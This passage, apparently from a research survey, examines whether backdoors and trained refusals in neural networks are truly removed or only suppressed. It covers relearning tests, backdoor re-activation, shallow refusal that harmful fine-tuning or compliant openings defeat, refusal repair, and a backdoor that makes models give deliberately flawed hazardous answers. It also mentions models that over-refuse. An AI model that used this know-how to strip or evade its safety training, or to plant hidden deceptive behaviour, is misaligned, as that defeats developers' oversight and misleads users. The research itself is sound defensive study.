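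The comparison is also uneven because SafeTrigger started from a chat model that already had refusal training, while SudoLM had to teach a base model to refuse. The new data also resembled the general questions that SudoLM's model had been trained to answer, which may have made it more likely to answer medical ones too. But trained refusal has the same problem when customers fine-tune on ordinary questions.

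Planted refusals triggered by an unusual string thus overstate how well trained refusal persists. The planted refusal that most resembled a trained one faded badly when the model was trained on ordinary instruction data, and so did those that *BackdoorLLM* tied to plain English phrases. A developer can't solve this by giving refusal a rarer trigger, because the model would then stop refusing harmful requests that don't contain the trigger.

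## When the behaviour stops, is it gone or only suppressed?

An attack success rate (ASR) near zero shows that a model with its current weights no longer responds to a particular trigger, but a short round of further training may restore the response. In the *Sleeper Agents* replication, the backdoor returned when the researchers trained the model to stop talking like a pirate, and some of Huang and colleagues' agents still recognised triggers that they had stopped acting on. A behaviour is suppressed if it stops appearing but returns after little further training, and removed if the model would have to learn it again from scratch. The difference also matters for refusals that fine-tuning has eroded, and for the harmful abilities that refusal training is supposed to stop a model from using.

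### The relearning test

Researchers can distinguish suppression from removal by trying to bring the behaviour back. They briefly retrain the cleaned model on a few examples of the behaviour, and do the same to a similar model that never showed it. If the behaviour appears much faster in the cleaned model, some of the mechanism behind it has probably survived.

The calculation for on-trigger training, run in reverse, shows why ASR can miss this. With p again the probability of the target behaviour on a triggered input, and z = log(p / (1 − p)), one small training step towards that behaviour raises z by about

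Δz ≈ η (1 − p) |∇z|²

ASR reflects only p, but how fast the behaviour returns also depends on the gradient, ∇z. Suppose, with invented numbers, that p is 1% in two models, but η|∇z|² is 1 in a cleaned model and 0.05 in a model that never had the backdoor. If η|∇z|² stays constant in each model, five training steps raise p to 46% in the cleaned model and to 1.3% in the other.

The comparison model is essential, because a network can learn some backdoors from scratch from a handful of examples.

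### How quickly cleaned image classifiers relapse

Min, Qin and colleagues ran this test in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024), using networks that sort small images into ten categories. They planted four backdoors, with triggers that included a patch in the corner of the image and faint noise across all of it. They then cleaned the networks with five published defences: Wu and Wang's pruning method (ANP), three kinds of fine-tuning, and BTI-DBF, which reconstructs a trigger and trains the network to ignore it.

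For the relearning test, they retrained each network for five passes through 1,000 images, one to ten of which contained the trigger. The table averages the results over the four backdoors.

| Network | ASR before retraining (%) | ASR after retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| Cleaned with ANP | 1.5 | 83.9 |
| Cleaned with I-BAU | 2.9 | 98.3 |
| Cleaned with FT-SAM | 3.0 | 87.3 |
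| Cleaned with FST | 0.7 | 93.9 |
| Cleaned with BTI-DBF | 1.5 | 92.1 |
| Trained on the actual trigger with correct labels | 1.3 | 2.2 |

Before retraining, the network cleaned with FST had about the same ASR as one that had never had a backdoor. For the noise backdoor, retraining on 1,000 images, only one of which contained the trigger, raised the cleaned network's ASR from 0.8% to 99.9%. The same retraining raised the never-backdoored network's ASR only from 0.9% to 8.1%.

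The test had to use only a few triggered images. Min, Qin and colleagues note that ten images with the corner patch would have taught the backdoor to a clean network too, so the test could not have distinguished a suppressed backdoor from a newly learned one.

Of these methods, only training on the actual trigger removed the backdoor lastingly. When retrained on the noise backdoor, the resulting network learned it less than a network that had never been backdoored (4.9% against 8.1%). It may therefore have learned to ignore the trigger rather than returned to the state of a network that had never seen it.

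To explain the relapses, the researchers mixed the weights of the backdoored network, W₀, with those of the cleaned one, W₁:

W(t) = (1 − t) W₀ + t W₁

As the weights moved from the cleaned network back towards the backdoored one, the attack success rate in the ordinary cleaned networks passed 20% somewhere past the halfway mark. In the network trained on the actual trigger, the rate stayed low until the mixture was more than 80% backdoored. Ordinary cleaning apparently stops as soon as the behaviour disappears, which leaves the weights close to a setting where the backdoor still works.

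Their own defence, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), is designed to push the weights further from the backdoored network. At each step, it computes the training update at a point shifted back towards that network, where the backdoor is stronger and the update can still correct it. With PAM, ASR was 2.2% after cleaning and 4.6% after retraining.

### Waking a backdoor without changing the weights

A change to the input can also bring a backdoor back. Min, Qin and colleagues trained a generator to make small image changes that imitate the effect of retraining. These changes raised the attack success rate on cleaned networks by an average of 66 percentage points. The first version of the generator also fooled a network that had never been backdoored, so they added a penalty for this.

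Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, searched for small changes to the original trigger. In networks cleaned with FST, these changes raised the average attack success rate across seven backdoors from 2.4% to 96.5%. Their control weakens this as evidence that the backdoors survived. On the same set of images, the search succeeded on 85% of attempts against networks that had never had a backdoor, and on 94% against cleaned ones. Most of the effect there came from the general weakness of image classifiers to small, carefully chosen changes. The evidence for surviving backdoors is stronger on a set with 200 categories, where the figures were 40% and 71%.

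They also looked for the backdoor inside the network. Their backdoor existence coefficient takes the neurons that respond most to the trigger and measures how similar their activations are in two networks. With S for that similarity, the coefficient is the average over layers of

(S(cleaned, backdoored) − S(clean, backdoored)) / (1 − S(clean, backdoored))

The score is 1 for the backdoored network and 0 for a clean one. Many networks still scored high after backdoor removal, although their attack success rate was close to zero, and higher scores usually went with easier re-activation of the backdoor.

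### A harder test in 2026

In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) treat the backdoor as a task that the network learned and now has to forget. They call unlearning complete when the cleaned network gives the same outputs as a never-backdoored one, on both clean and triggered inputs. That definition is too weak on its own, because a network can meet it and still relapse quickly, so they add relearning tests.

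BI-BAU is based on the theory that the forgetting task should push the weights directly against the change that installed the backdoor, and at right angles to the directions that affect the network's ordinary performance. The method approximates this without the trigger. It searches for altered images that still look like their true category but that the backdoored network gives the attacker's label, then trains the network on them with the correct label.

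The table averages results over ten backdoors, several of them designed to be hard to separate from ordinary image features.

| Method | ASR after cleaning (%) | ASR after retraining (%) | Accuracy on clean images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0 | – | 90.3 |
| BTI-DBF | 25.5 | 68.3 | 85.9 |
| ANP | 17.1 | 51.4 | 86.3 |
| SAU | 10.8 | 77.7 | 84.4 |
| PAM | 12.9 | 45.2 | 83.1 |
| BI-BAU | 3.9 | 12.5 | 84.2 |
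| Training on the actual trigger | 0.4 | 10.0 | 87.4 |

PAM did far worse in this study than in its developers' tests, partly because the backdoors were harder. But the two studies' results also differ for the simple corner patch. After retraining, ASR with PAM was 4% in the 2024 study and 58% in this one, while with ANP it was 100% and 4%, respectively. Both studies used the same type of network and the same images, so the result of a relearning test evidently depends a good deal on the details of the backdoor, the cleaning and the retraining.

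Even training on the actual trigger failed in one case, where a backdoor triggered by a faint reflection in the image returned to 71%. The comparison uses training on the actual trigger as its baseline and doesn't include a network that was never backdoored, so the backdoor may have survived or may just be quick to learn.

The study also shows that models with similar activations can differ in how readily a backdoor returns. On a backdoor triggered by a slight warping of the image, SAU and BI-BAU had almost identical existence coefficients, and ASR before retraining did not reveal a difference either. After retraining, ASR was 96% with SAU and 13% with BI-BAU.

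More thorough removal lowers accuracy when the backdoor is entangled with ordinary features. Zhu, Wei and colleagues designed two backdoors to be entangled in this way. The removal method BI-BAU kept their attack success rate below 10% after retraining, but accuracy on clean images fell from about 92% to 75%.

### Forgetting everything, then relearning the useful part

An earlier, blunter method, *Selective Amnesia* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2022), first makes the network forget almost everything and then restores only its main task. The forgetting step trains the network on a few clean images with random wrong labels and, for a task with ten categories, stops when accuracy falls below 20%. The recovery step trains it on correctly labelled images until accuracy is back to 97% of its original value.

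They designed it this way because of what they thought was wrong with ordinary fine-tuning. In their analysis, the amount that a network forgets about any input is proportional to the residual

residual = y − f(x)

which is the gap between the new labels y and the network's existing outputs f(x). A well-trained backdoored network already labels clean images correctly, so the residual is close to zero, the weights barely move, and the backdoor stays where it is. Random wrong labels make the residual as large as possible. The network then forgets its response to every input, including triggered inputs that nobody has shown it. Recovery brings back the main task because the test images resemble the recovery images, whereas triggered images resemble them less.

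In one check, a backdoored network was trained once on 1,000 clean images, a growing share of which had wrong labels. As that share rose, accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) both fell to almost zero, with ASR falling slightly faster. The full method reduced the ASR of a backdoor in a ten-category network from 100% to 2.1%, while accuracy fell only from 93.1% to 92.1%.

They score methods by fidelity:

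fidelity = (accuracy after − ASR after) / accuracy before

In this example, that gives (92.1 − 2.1) / 93.1, or about 97%. On another backdoor in the same type of network, selective amnesia scored 96%, while continuing to train on the same amount of clean data scored 40%.

The residual argument also helps explain some results on language models. Training a model to answer in a pirate voice removed backdoors that training on normal answers left in place, and pirate answers are much further from what the model would have written anyway. By the same reasoning, benign fine-tuning should damage refusal least when the new answers resemble the model's own.

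Fidelity combines accuracy and attack success rate (ASR), so a model can score high whether the backdoor was removed or only suppressed. There is some reason to suspect suppression, and the paper's subtitle uses that word. Forgetting changed the network's early layers little, and the largest changes were near the output. That makes recovery fast, but it could also preserve whatever detects the trigger.

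### Does eroded refusal come back as easily?

Refusal does return quickly. Guo and colleagues, whose benign fine-tuning had made refusal collapse, restored it with a few safety examples.

They also looked for the refusal inside the damaged model. At each layer, they estimated which words the activations would produce if the model had to answer at that point, and calculated

margin = highest score of any refusal word − highest score of any compliance word

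In the safe model, the margin on harmful requests became positive near the output. After benign fine-tuning, the score for refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but the score for compliance words rose earlier and further, so the margin stayed negative. When the researchers copied activations between the safe and damaged models, those from the final layer had the most effect on whether the model refused. Starting the model's response with a fixed refusal phrase halved unsafe answers without changing the weights.

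Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, needed even less data. They fine-tuned three open chat models on various datasets, then trained each on a single harmful question paired with a refusal. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests the models complied with before and after this repair.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on summarising dialogues | Fine-tuned on harmful examples |
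|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 30.9 → 0.0 | 95.5 → 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6 | 45.2 → 18.5 | 98.5 → 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1 | 33.9 → 10.3 | 98.8 → 10.0 |

Every repaired model was slightly safer than the original, and the summaries were about as good as before the repair. Repair with ten examples, the fewest OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts, also brought GPT-4.1 back from 12.4% to zero after fine-tuning on a different benign task.

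The repair used slightly more information than the one example, because selecting that example also drew on the original model. Zhang and colleagues searched 256 candidates for the one that would bring the model's responses to harmful requests closest to the original's while preserving the new task.

One of their datasets also planted a jailbreak backdoor. The repair example did not contain the trigger, yet the share of triggered harmful requests that Llama complied with fell from 93% to zero. *BackdoorLLM* had found that clean fine-tuning barely weakened backdoors of this kind. The contrast supports the idea that the repair has to train the behaviour the backdoor suppresses. Given the results with image classifiers, though, an ASR of zero is weak evidence that the backdoor is gone.

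### The missing control

None of this shows that the old refusal survived, because all the models in both studies had refusal training before anyone damaged them. To test whether the speed of repair depends on that history, the researchers would have to give the same few examples to a model that had never learned to refuse. If it refused just as well afterwards, the apparent recovery would be ordinary learning from strong examples.

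That possibility is realistic because Yu and colleagues found refusal circuits in base models, and a few examples might be enough to strengthen them even without earlier refusal training. The same finding makes a clean control hard to obtain. A base model already refuses some requests, and it also follows instructions poorly. A better comparison would be a copy of that base model trained to follow instructions on data with all refusals removed.

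Guo and colleagues measured the model's internals and found a refusal signal before any repair, which relearning speed can't show. But their measurements also need the control. A language model tends to continue whatever text it is given, so a model that never learned to refuse might also complete a refusal that someone else had begun.

A single example could also make a model refuse too broadly. Zhang and colleagues report stable scores on tests of general knowledge, writing and coding, but those tests contain few harmless requests that sound alarming, which is where over-refusal usually appears.

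Other repairs use the original model more directly. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes copying the original model's refusal direction into the weights of the fine-tuned one, without any training. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares a repaired Qwen model with the original by their losses on individual harmful examples. By the third step of the repair, the correlation was 0.996. The paper concludes that the original safety behaviour can still be recovered after fine-tuning. The correlation shows that the same examples have relatively high or low losses in both models, but not that both models refuse the same requests.

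Some repairs are also incomplete. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025), restored models still failed 44.5% of the time on a test that began their responses with compliant words. Measuring refusals only on plain requests would have missed most of that weakness.

### Who benefits from a cheap repair?

Easily restored refusal helps honest developers. Someone who adapts an open-weight model to summarise dialogues can measure its refusal rate afterwards and add a few safety examples if it has fallen. A company that fine-tunes models for customers can do this every time. In Zhang and colleagues' test on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the repair took about a minute of extra computing and reduced unsafe answers to zero. Wang and colleagues' secret-prompt defence left 6.9% of answers unsafe in the same test and hurt performance on the customer's task more.

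None of this stops someone who wants the model to comply, because they can leave out the repair. Tamper resistance depends on how much effort it takes to stop a model refusing, whereas the relearning test measures how much it takes to make the model refuse again. Refusal can be very easy both to restore and to suppress, as it was in Guo and colleagues' models. The surviving traces that worry the buyer of a backdoored model therefore help the developer of a safe one only while whoever controls the model wants it to refuse.

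### The ability underneath the refusal

Like backdoor removal, refusal training can be an attempt to remove a behaviour, in this case answering harmful requests. A low rate of harmful answers then has the same weakness as a low ASR, because it doesn't show whether the behaviour is gone or only suppressed. Min, Qin and colleagues draw this parallel, citing earlier work in which safety-trained models kept harmful abilities from pretraining, and further training could bring those abilities out.

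Guo and colleagues' results support it more directly. The models learned nothing harmful from the benign data, yet they went on to answer most harmful requests unsafely, so the content of those answers must have come from what they already knew. It is less clear how dangerous the answers were, since a judge can mark a response as unsafe even if it would be of little practical use.

A relearning test for harmful ability would compare a refusing model with one that never acquired the ability, for instance because its developers filtered the subject out of its pretraining data. The test should measure how much further training each model needs to give competent help, rather than how much it needs to stop refusing.

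Refusal may therefore resemble both a planted backdoor and an attempt to remove one. Guo and colleagues' damaged models still had a refusal signal, but a tendency to comply had overridden it. That tendency was already present before the damage, when refusal suppressed it. A repair that only strengthens the refusal signal leaves the tendency to comply in place, so a developer who has restored a model's refusals should fine-tune a copy on ordinary data again and check whether the refusals last longer than they did the first time.

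## What makes a trained refusal harder to remove?

A few examples can restore a model's refusals but don't make them last. Research on backdoors suggests some properties that might. Backdoors survived fine-tuning better when the loss around them was flat, survived pruning better when they shared neurons that the network uses for its ordinary tasks, and were harder to remove when the model contained several of them. Researchers have tried to build flatness and a kind of sharing into refusal. They have also tried to make refusal extend further into the response, and to give the model a different behaviour to fall back on once refusal has been removed.

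### Refusal in the first few words

Most refusals open with the same few phrases. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96% of its responses to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then tested base models, which had no refusal training. When they started each response with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to 2.1% in Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% in Gemma-7B. A base model can already complete a refusal when given its opening words, so refusal training could make the model look safe by changing only the first few words of its responses.

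Chat models seem to have learned this shortcut. At each token of a set of harmful answers, the researchers measured the KL divergence between the chat model and its base model, which is a measure of how much their predictions for the next token differ. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. They call this shallow safety alignment. It can arise because the probability of a harmful answer is a product:

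P(harmful answer) = P(its first token) × P(the rest, given the first token)

The probability of a harmful response is the probability that the model starts to comply multiplied by the probability that it continues once it has started. Training can bring this product close to zero by lowering only the first factor, leaving the second close to 1. Ordinary refusal training does little to change the second factor. People don't normally write examples in which someone starts to comply and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening that training could penalize.

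Because refusal is concentrated in the first few tokens of a response, it often fails when the response already begins with harmful text. Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to give a harmful answer in 42% to 57% of such cases, depending on the length of the opening. This concentration also helps explain why refusal is so easy to train away. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the model on harmful examples, the gradients were largest at the first few tokens, and the model's predictions changed most there.

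Their remedy is to train on "safety recovery examples", in which the response starts with part of a harmful answer and then turns into a refusal. The training minimises

α · loss(refusal, given a harmful request and the first k tokens of a harmful answer) + (1 − α) · loss(the model's original answer, given a benign request)

In half of the examples k is zero, which is ordinary refusal training, and in the rest it is a random number up to 100. After this training, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued a harmful opening in only 3% to 5% of cases. Its answers to ordinary requests became slightly worse, with their win rate against an older model's answers falling from 51.8% to 49.5%.

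The gain in tamper resistance was much smaller. The deepened model lost less of its refusal than the original did under benign fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on harmful examples still broke its refusal, although its share of harmful answers was lower than the original's in several tests.

### Protecting the opening instead

Qi and colleagues also tried the opposite approach, which is to accept that refusal depends on the opening and protect the opening during later fine-tuning. They multiply the learning signal from each token of the new data by

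w = 2 / (1 + e^(−βΔ)), where Δ = log(original probability of the token) − log(current probability)

At the start the two probabilities are equal, so w is 1 and training proceeds as usual. As fine-tuning makes a token more likely than it was in the original model, w shrinks. Suppose a token has become ten times as likely. With β = 2, which the researchers used for most of the opening tokens, w is about 0.02, so training on that token has almost stopped. With β = 0.1, which they used for the rest of the response, w is still 0.89.

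The table shows how often Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers after each kind of fine-tuning. It started at about 1.5%.

| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary fine-tuning (%) | Protected opening (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9 | 4.6 |
| Examples that plant a jailbreak backdoor, tested with the trigger | 90.9 | 10.9 |
| Summarising dialogues | 23.4 | 3.2 |
| Writing database queries | 15.4 | 3.2 |
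| School mathematics | 3.3 | 2.0 |

The model still learned its new tasks, though somewhat less well. It scored 50.1 instead of 51.7 on summaries, and its accuracy in mathematics was 37.4% instead of 41.7%. These results are much better than those from deepening, but they require whoever does the fine-tuning to use the protected method. A company that fine-tunes models for customers can insist on it, but someone who has downloaded the weights can ignore it, just as they can leave out Wang and colleagues' secret prompt.

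### Is depth the right goal?

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer an explanation of why refusal training stays shallow even when its examples contain whole refusals. Language models tend to continue a response in the way it has begun. After the first few words of a refusal, the base model can already predict most of what follows, so there is little error left to learn from. They prove that if the model gives every later token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its predictions at those tokens is less than

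C · √(2ε)

where C is a constant that limits how strongly the weights can affect the model's raw scores. As ε approaches zero, so does the gradient.

The measured probabilities fall well short of this ideal. In the Llama models that Lyu and colleagues tested, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening, but they describe values around 0.5 as high for ordinary prose. With ε = 0.5, the limit is C, which is too loose to rule anything out. The tendency they describe is plausible and fits the evidence, but the theorem doesn't show how strong it is in a real model.

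If models tend to continue whatever they have begun, a response that turns harmful partway through may stay harmful even when it opened with a long refusal. Lyu and colleagues found that this happens. They conclude that a model has to learn to return to refusing from any point in a response, and that protecting a longer opening is not enough. A first version of this training made models more robust to harmful text in the middle of a response.

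*ShallowDefend* (2026) instead keeps the safeguard near the start of the response. Its model first writes an assessment of the request, then a decision that determines what follows. The difference from the untrained model is spread over the assessment, peaks around the decision and then fades. This replaces a stock phrase with a judgement, which should be harder to displace by changing a few words. But the response still depends heavily on one decision, and the measured difference doesn't show how well that decision would survive fine-tuning.

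*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) introduces another approach, DeepRefusal, which erases refusal directions at random during training so that the model has to learn to refuse without them. The method aims to create alternative routes to refusal, like those that make a backdoor harder to remove with a single edit.

*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) still describes deep alignment as an open challenge, and proposes moving safety training into pretraining. The evidence for shallow alignment has limits. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, notes that it comes from selected models and settings, and that finding refusal in a few places doesn't show that safety as a whole is a filter added on top. Qi and colleagues measured models from 2023 and 2024 that nearly always refused with the same few phrases. Models trained to reason about a request first, or to offer a safe partial answer, may depend less on their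 opening words.

### Keeping the reward high nearby

Backdoors in steep, narrow basins collapse when fine-tuning moves the weights a little, so a refusal in a broad, flat region should last longer. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, designed a form of reinforcement learning for this purpose, called FRPO. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward of the model's current responses. FRPO maximises the average reward of the worst model nearby:

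maximise over π: the lowest average reward of any Q with KL(Q, π) ≤ ρ

Here π is the model in training, Q is a version that later fine-tuning might produce, and ρ limits how far Q may be from π. The distance is again a KL divergence, so "nearby" means that two models write similar things, whether or not their weights are similar. (The full objective also has a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.)

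Nobody could try every possible Q, but the inner problem has an exact solution. For each prompt, FRPO maximises

−λ · log(average of e^(−r/λ))

where r is the reward of a response and the average runs over the model's possible responses. A small λ makes bad responses count for more, and a very large λ gives back the ordinary average.

As an invented example, suppose one model earns a safety reward of 0.8 on every response, while another earns 1 on 85% of responses and 0 on the other 15%. The second has the higher average, 0.85, so it scores better under ordinary training. With λ = 0.2, the FRPO scores are 0.80 for the first model and 0.37 for the second. The first is better because fine-tuning can easily make a model do more often what it already does occasionally, and a model that almost never gives a very bad response has little of that behavior to amplify.

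Sabbaghi and colleagues trained versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B with FRPO and with GRPO, a standard method, on the same 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts. The two methods produced about equally safe models. After further training on general instructions or mathematics, the FRPO versions refused more harmful requests than the GRPO versions, and the gap after mathematics was larger for Mistral than for Qwen. The FRPO version of Mistral also refused more across 48 combinations of data, learning rate and other settings.

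One possible explanation is that the FRPO model simply learned less from the new data. The scores after mathematics training suggest otherwise.

| Mistral after fine-tuning on mathematics | GRPO (%) | FRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 55.5 | 56.2 |
| General knowledge | 54.1 | 54.2 |
| Following instructions | 38.0 | 37.0 |
| Programming | 24.4 | 24.4 |

FRPO also needs no extra computation. But when the later training was reinforcement learning for helpfulness, smaller values of λ preserved more safety and made the models slightly less helpful.

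The GRPO model had the higher safety reward early in fine-tuning and fell behind only as it moved further from its starting point. A developer who compared the two models at release, or after a very short test, would have chosen the less durable one.

The researchers also combined GRPO with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for flat regions in weight space. This helped, but less than FRPO did, which considers only changes in what the model writes. One might expect this if refusal is sensitive to only a few kinds of weight change.

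In principle, FRPO also covers hostile changes, because it is designed for the worst Q within the limit. But the limit applies to the average over all prompts, so a model that changed greatly on harmful requests and hardly at all on others could still fall within it. The experiments used only benign later training, so they provide good evidence for persistence and none yet for tamper resistance.

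### Watermarks that owners want to keep

Companies that own models have also wanted durable backdoors so that they can identify stolen copies. A developer plants a backdoor, called an ownership watermark, in its own model and later tests how a suspected copy responds to secret inputs. Adi and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, trained image classifiers to give chosen labels to a set of abstract pictures. These watermarks survived later training better when the network had learned them from the beginning than when the researchers added them to a finished network.

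*How Robust Is Image Classification Deep Neural Network Watermarking?* (Lukas et al., 2022) later tested a range of watermarks against a range of removal methods and found that none was robust in practice.

An ordinary watermark is vulnerable partly because the network can store it separately from its main task. A thief who trains a copy on the original model's answers usually reproduces the main task but not the watermark, because the thief never asks about the secret inputs that trigger it. In *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* (2021), Jia and colleagues addressed this by training the network to represent watermarked and ordinary inputs with the same features, so that a copy good enough to be useful would tend to inherit the watermark. This reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point on average.

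Developers could try to make refusal harder to remove by tying it to abilities that an adversary wants to keep, as Liu and colleagues tied a backdoor to a speech network's ordinary function.

### Tying refusal to the recognition of harm

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) strengthen a different connection, starting from the separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B, these directions are most similar around the middle of the network and nearly at right angles in the later layers. They also found that a model can fail to represent a disguised request as harmful, then represent its own answer as harmful while writing it.

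HARC trains the model to activate both directions together. With p_harm and p_ref for the cosine similarity between the model's activations and each direction, the loss on a harmful request is

max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

On a harmful request, this loss is zero once both similarities reach the margin m, set to 0.5. On a harmless request, it penalises any positive similarity to either direction. HARC applies the same rule to the request and to the beginning of the response, and adds terms that train explicit refusals and keep benign answers close to the original model's. The loss trains harm recognition and refusal to appear on the same inputs, which made their directions more alike, but nothing in it makes refusal depend on recognising harm.

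The table compares HARC with other methods on Llama-3.1-8B. The harm score, from 0 to 1, is an average over four kinds of hostile prompt, and utility is an average over five tests. The last column shows how much harmful fine-tuning each model withstood, as a multiple of what HARC withstood.

| Training | Harm score | Harmless requests refused (%) | Utility (%) | Harmful fine-tuning withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
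| None beyond the released model | 0.43 | 10.9 | 66.8 | – |
| Supervised refusals | 0.16 | 23.9 | 64.7 | About 1 |
| HARC | 0.09 | 3.5 | 67.0 | 1 |
| Circuit Breakers | 0.12 | 11.3 | 66.6 | About 2.5 |
| RepBend | 0.08 | 87.8 | 55.1 | Never failed in the test |

HARC gave the best balance against hostile prompts, although its advantage in over-refusal did not carry over to larger models. In Qwen-2.5-72B, refusals on one set of harmless requests rose from 2.7% to 14.8%. HARC was no better than ordinary supervised refusal training at withstanding changes to the weights. Chua and colleagues, who designed it for hosted models, explain that HARC changes only a small part of the activation space. This leaves other abilities alone, but it also means that someone undoing HARC has to change only that small part back.

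Circuit Breakers and RepBend alter the model's internal processing of harmful content more broadly. RepBend's durability means little, because the model refused nearly everything. But Circuit Breakers lasted longer than HARC in Llama with almost the same utility as the released model, so a broader change doesn't always reduce utility much. Such a change is hard to rely on, though, because in Qwen-2.5-7B Circuit Breakers lowered the harm score only from 0.63 to 0.51.

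HARC also differs from an entangled watermark because it links refusal to the model's representation of harmfulness, and an adversary doesn't need the model to recognise harm. Destroying an entangled watermark damages the task the thief stole the model for, but an adversary can break HARC's link without losing anything they want. This kind of coupling can make refusal more reliable, but it doesn't give an adversary a reason to leave refusal in place.

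### Bad answers after refusal has gone

The other methods try to keep refusal in the model. In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) assumes that someone will remove it and changes how the model answers afterwards. The released model refuses harmful requests as usual, but if someone erases its refusal direction, it gives fluent, confident answers that contain serious errors.

Russinovich installs a backdoor that is triggered by a change in the weights instead of the usual pattern in the input. The training simulates the removal of refusal and teaches the model to give flawed answers in that state. Separate loss terms train the unmodified model to keep refusing harmful requests and to answer benign ones as before.

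A harmless test shows that the simulation matters. Russinovich trained Qwen3-14B to write a fixed marker in response to certain prompts, either with the simulated removal or without it.

| Training | Marker in the unmodified model (%) | Marker after refusal removal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| With simulated removal | 0.55 | 99.98 |
| Without it | 78.31 | 0.14 |

Both versions had the same terms protecting normal behaviour, so the difference comes from the state in which the model learned the marker. In the second row, an edit aimed at refusal also suppressed a newly trained behaviour unrelated to harm.

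The main experiments tested eight models on hazardous chemical and biological requests. A judge model checked the answers for fatal flaws, meaning errors that make a procedure fail as written for reasons a layperson wouldn't know. Seven models met the criteria Russinovich set in advance. After removal, 51% to 90% of their answers had fatal flaws, 27 to 84 percentage points more than in undefended models. The rate for the eighth model, Qwen3.5-9B, was only 20%.

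An adversary can also ask many times and combine the answers. The last column of the next table shows how often this produced a fully usable result.

| Model after refusal removal | Flawed answers, undefended (%) | Flawed answers, defended (%) | Usable after combining many defended answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 19 | 90 | 8 |
| gemma-4-31B | 2 | 86 | 25 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 13 | 51 | 63 |
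| gpt-oss-20b | 45 | 73 | No valid measurement |

Errors that vary between answers cancel out in a vote, but an error the model repeats can win it. The defence is therefore much weaker in Qwen3.5-27B than its rate of flawed answers suggests. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because correcting for a human expert's verdicts roughly halves the estimated benefit. In a sample, the expert confirmed 86% of the judge's fatal verdicts but found many more flaws in the answers the judge passed.

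In Qwen3-14B, the behaviour survived some further training. Reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance removed refusal but left fatal flaws in about 63% of answers, since a confident wrong answer looks like compliance. Fine-tuning on correct but harmless material lowered the rate from 83% to 42%, though the model became vaguer rather than more accurate. It still got about 16% of critical details right, compared with 52% for an undefended model. Training on relevant information from outside the model weakened the defence more, lowering the rate of fatal flaws to 30%. The defence can therefore make a model unreliable, but it can't stop someone who can get the information elsewhere.

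The defense also doesn't protect against hostile prompts that get past refusal without changing the weights, because they don't trigger the flawed answers. And it works only for a model's first release, since an adversary can use the original version if it is already public.

### Who is misled?

The obvious objection is that the false answers may reach people who didn't remove the refusals. People share modified copies of open-weight models, and others download them for ordinary reasons, such as avoiding over-refusal. Russinovich acknowledges that these users could receive confident falsehoods. He recommends that any release carry a notice and a record of where the model came from, and he has not released any of the defended models. A notice would not make the defense ineffective, because knowing that errors exist doesn't reveal which details are wrong. But a user two or three copies removed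 from the original may never see it.

False answers can also be dangerous, because a procedure that fails is not necessarily safe. In a check of 448 answers, 6.9% of those from defended models might have increased the hazard, compared with 1.3% of the naturally flawed answers from undefended models. The defended models also gave false answers to harmful requests for procedures on subjects outside the training data. Even when its refusals had not been removed, gpt-oss-20b gave specific wrong values about 5 percentage points more often on benign questions about laboratory protocols. The other models mostly changed less.

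Honest developers could also set off the flawed answers by accident. Guo and colleagues showed that ordinary fine-tuning can unintentionally destroy refusal. Reinforcement learning set off the flawed answers without any direct edit to the weights, so the trigger seems broader than the edit Russinovich simulated. If accidental loss of refusal also sets them off, a developer who fine-tuned the model for a chemistry course might get a model that was wrong about some procedures and showed no sign of it. Russinovich tested benign fine-tuning only after someone had deliberately removed refusal, so this question remains open and should be answered before anyone releases such a model.

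### Persistence can protect the wrong behaviour

All of these methods could protect harmful behaviour as well as good behaviour. FRPO works with any reward, and Sabbaghi and colleagues used it to train a model in mathematics before fine-tuning the model on programming. Accuracy in mathematics fell from 73.0% to 64.5%, compared with a fall from 73.0% to 42.3% for a model first trained in the ordinary way, and the two models programmed equally well. This helps anyone who wants to preserve a skill, but an attacker could instead choose a reward for a planted behaviour. Russinovich likewise warns that people could use his method maliciously to implant conditionally misleading behaviour.

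Qi and colleagues largely prevented a new jailbreak backdoor from forming by protecting the opening words of responses during fine-tuning. The same formula would also make a backdoor already in the starting model harder to remove, because a defender using on-trigger training has to change the first words of the triggered responses, and the method slows that change.

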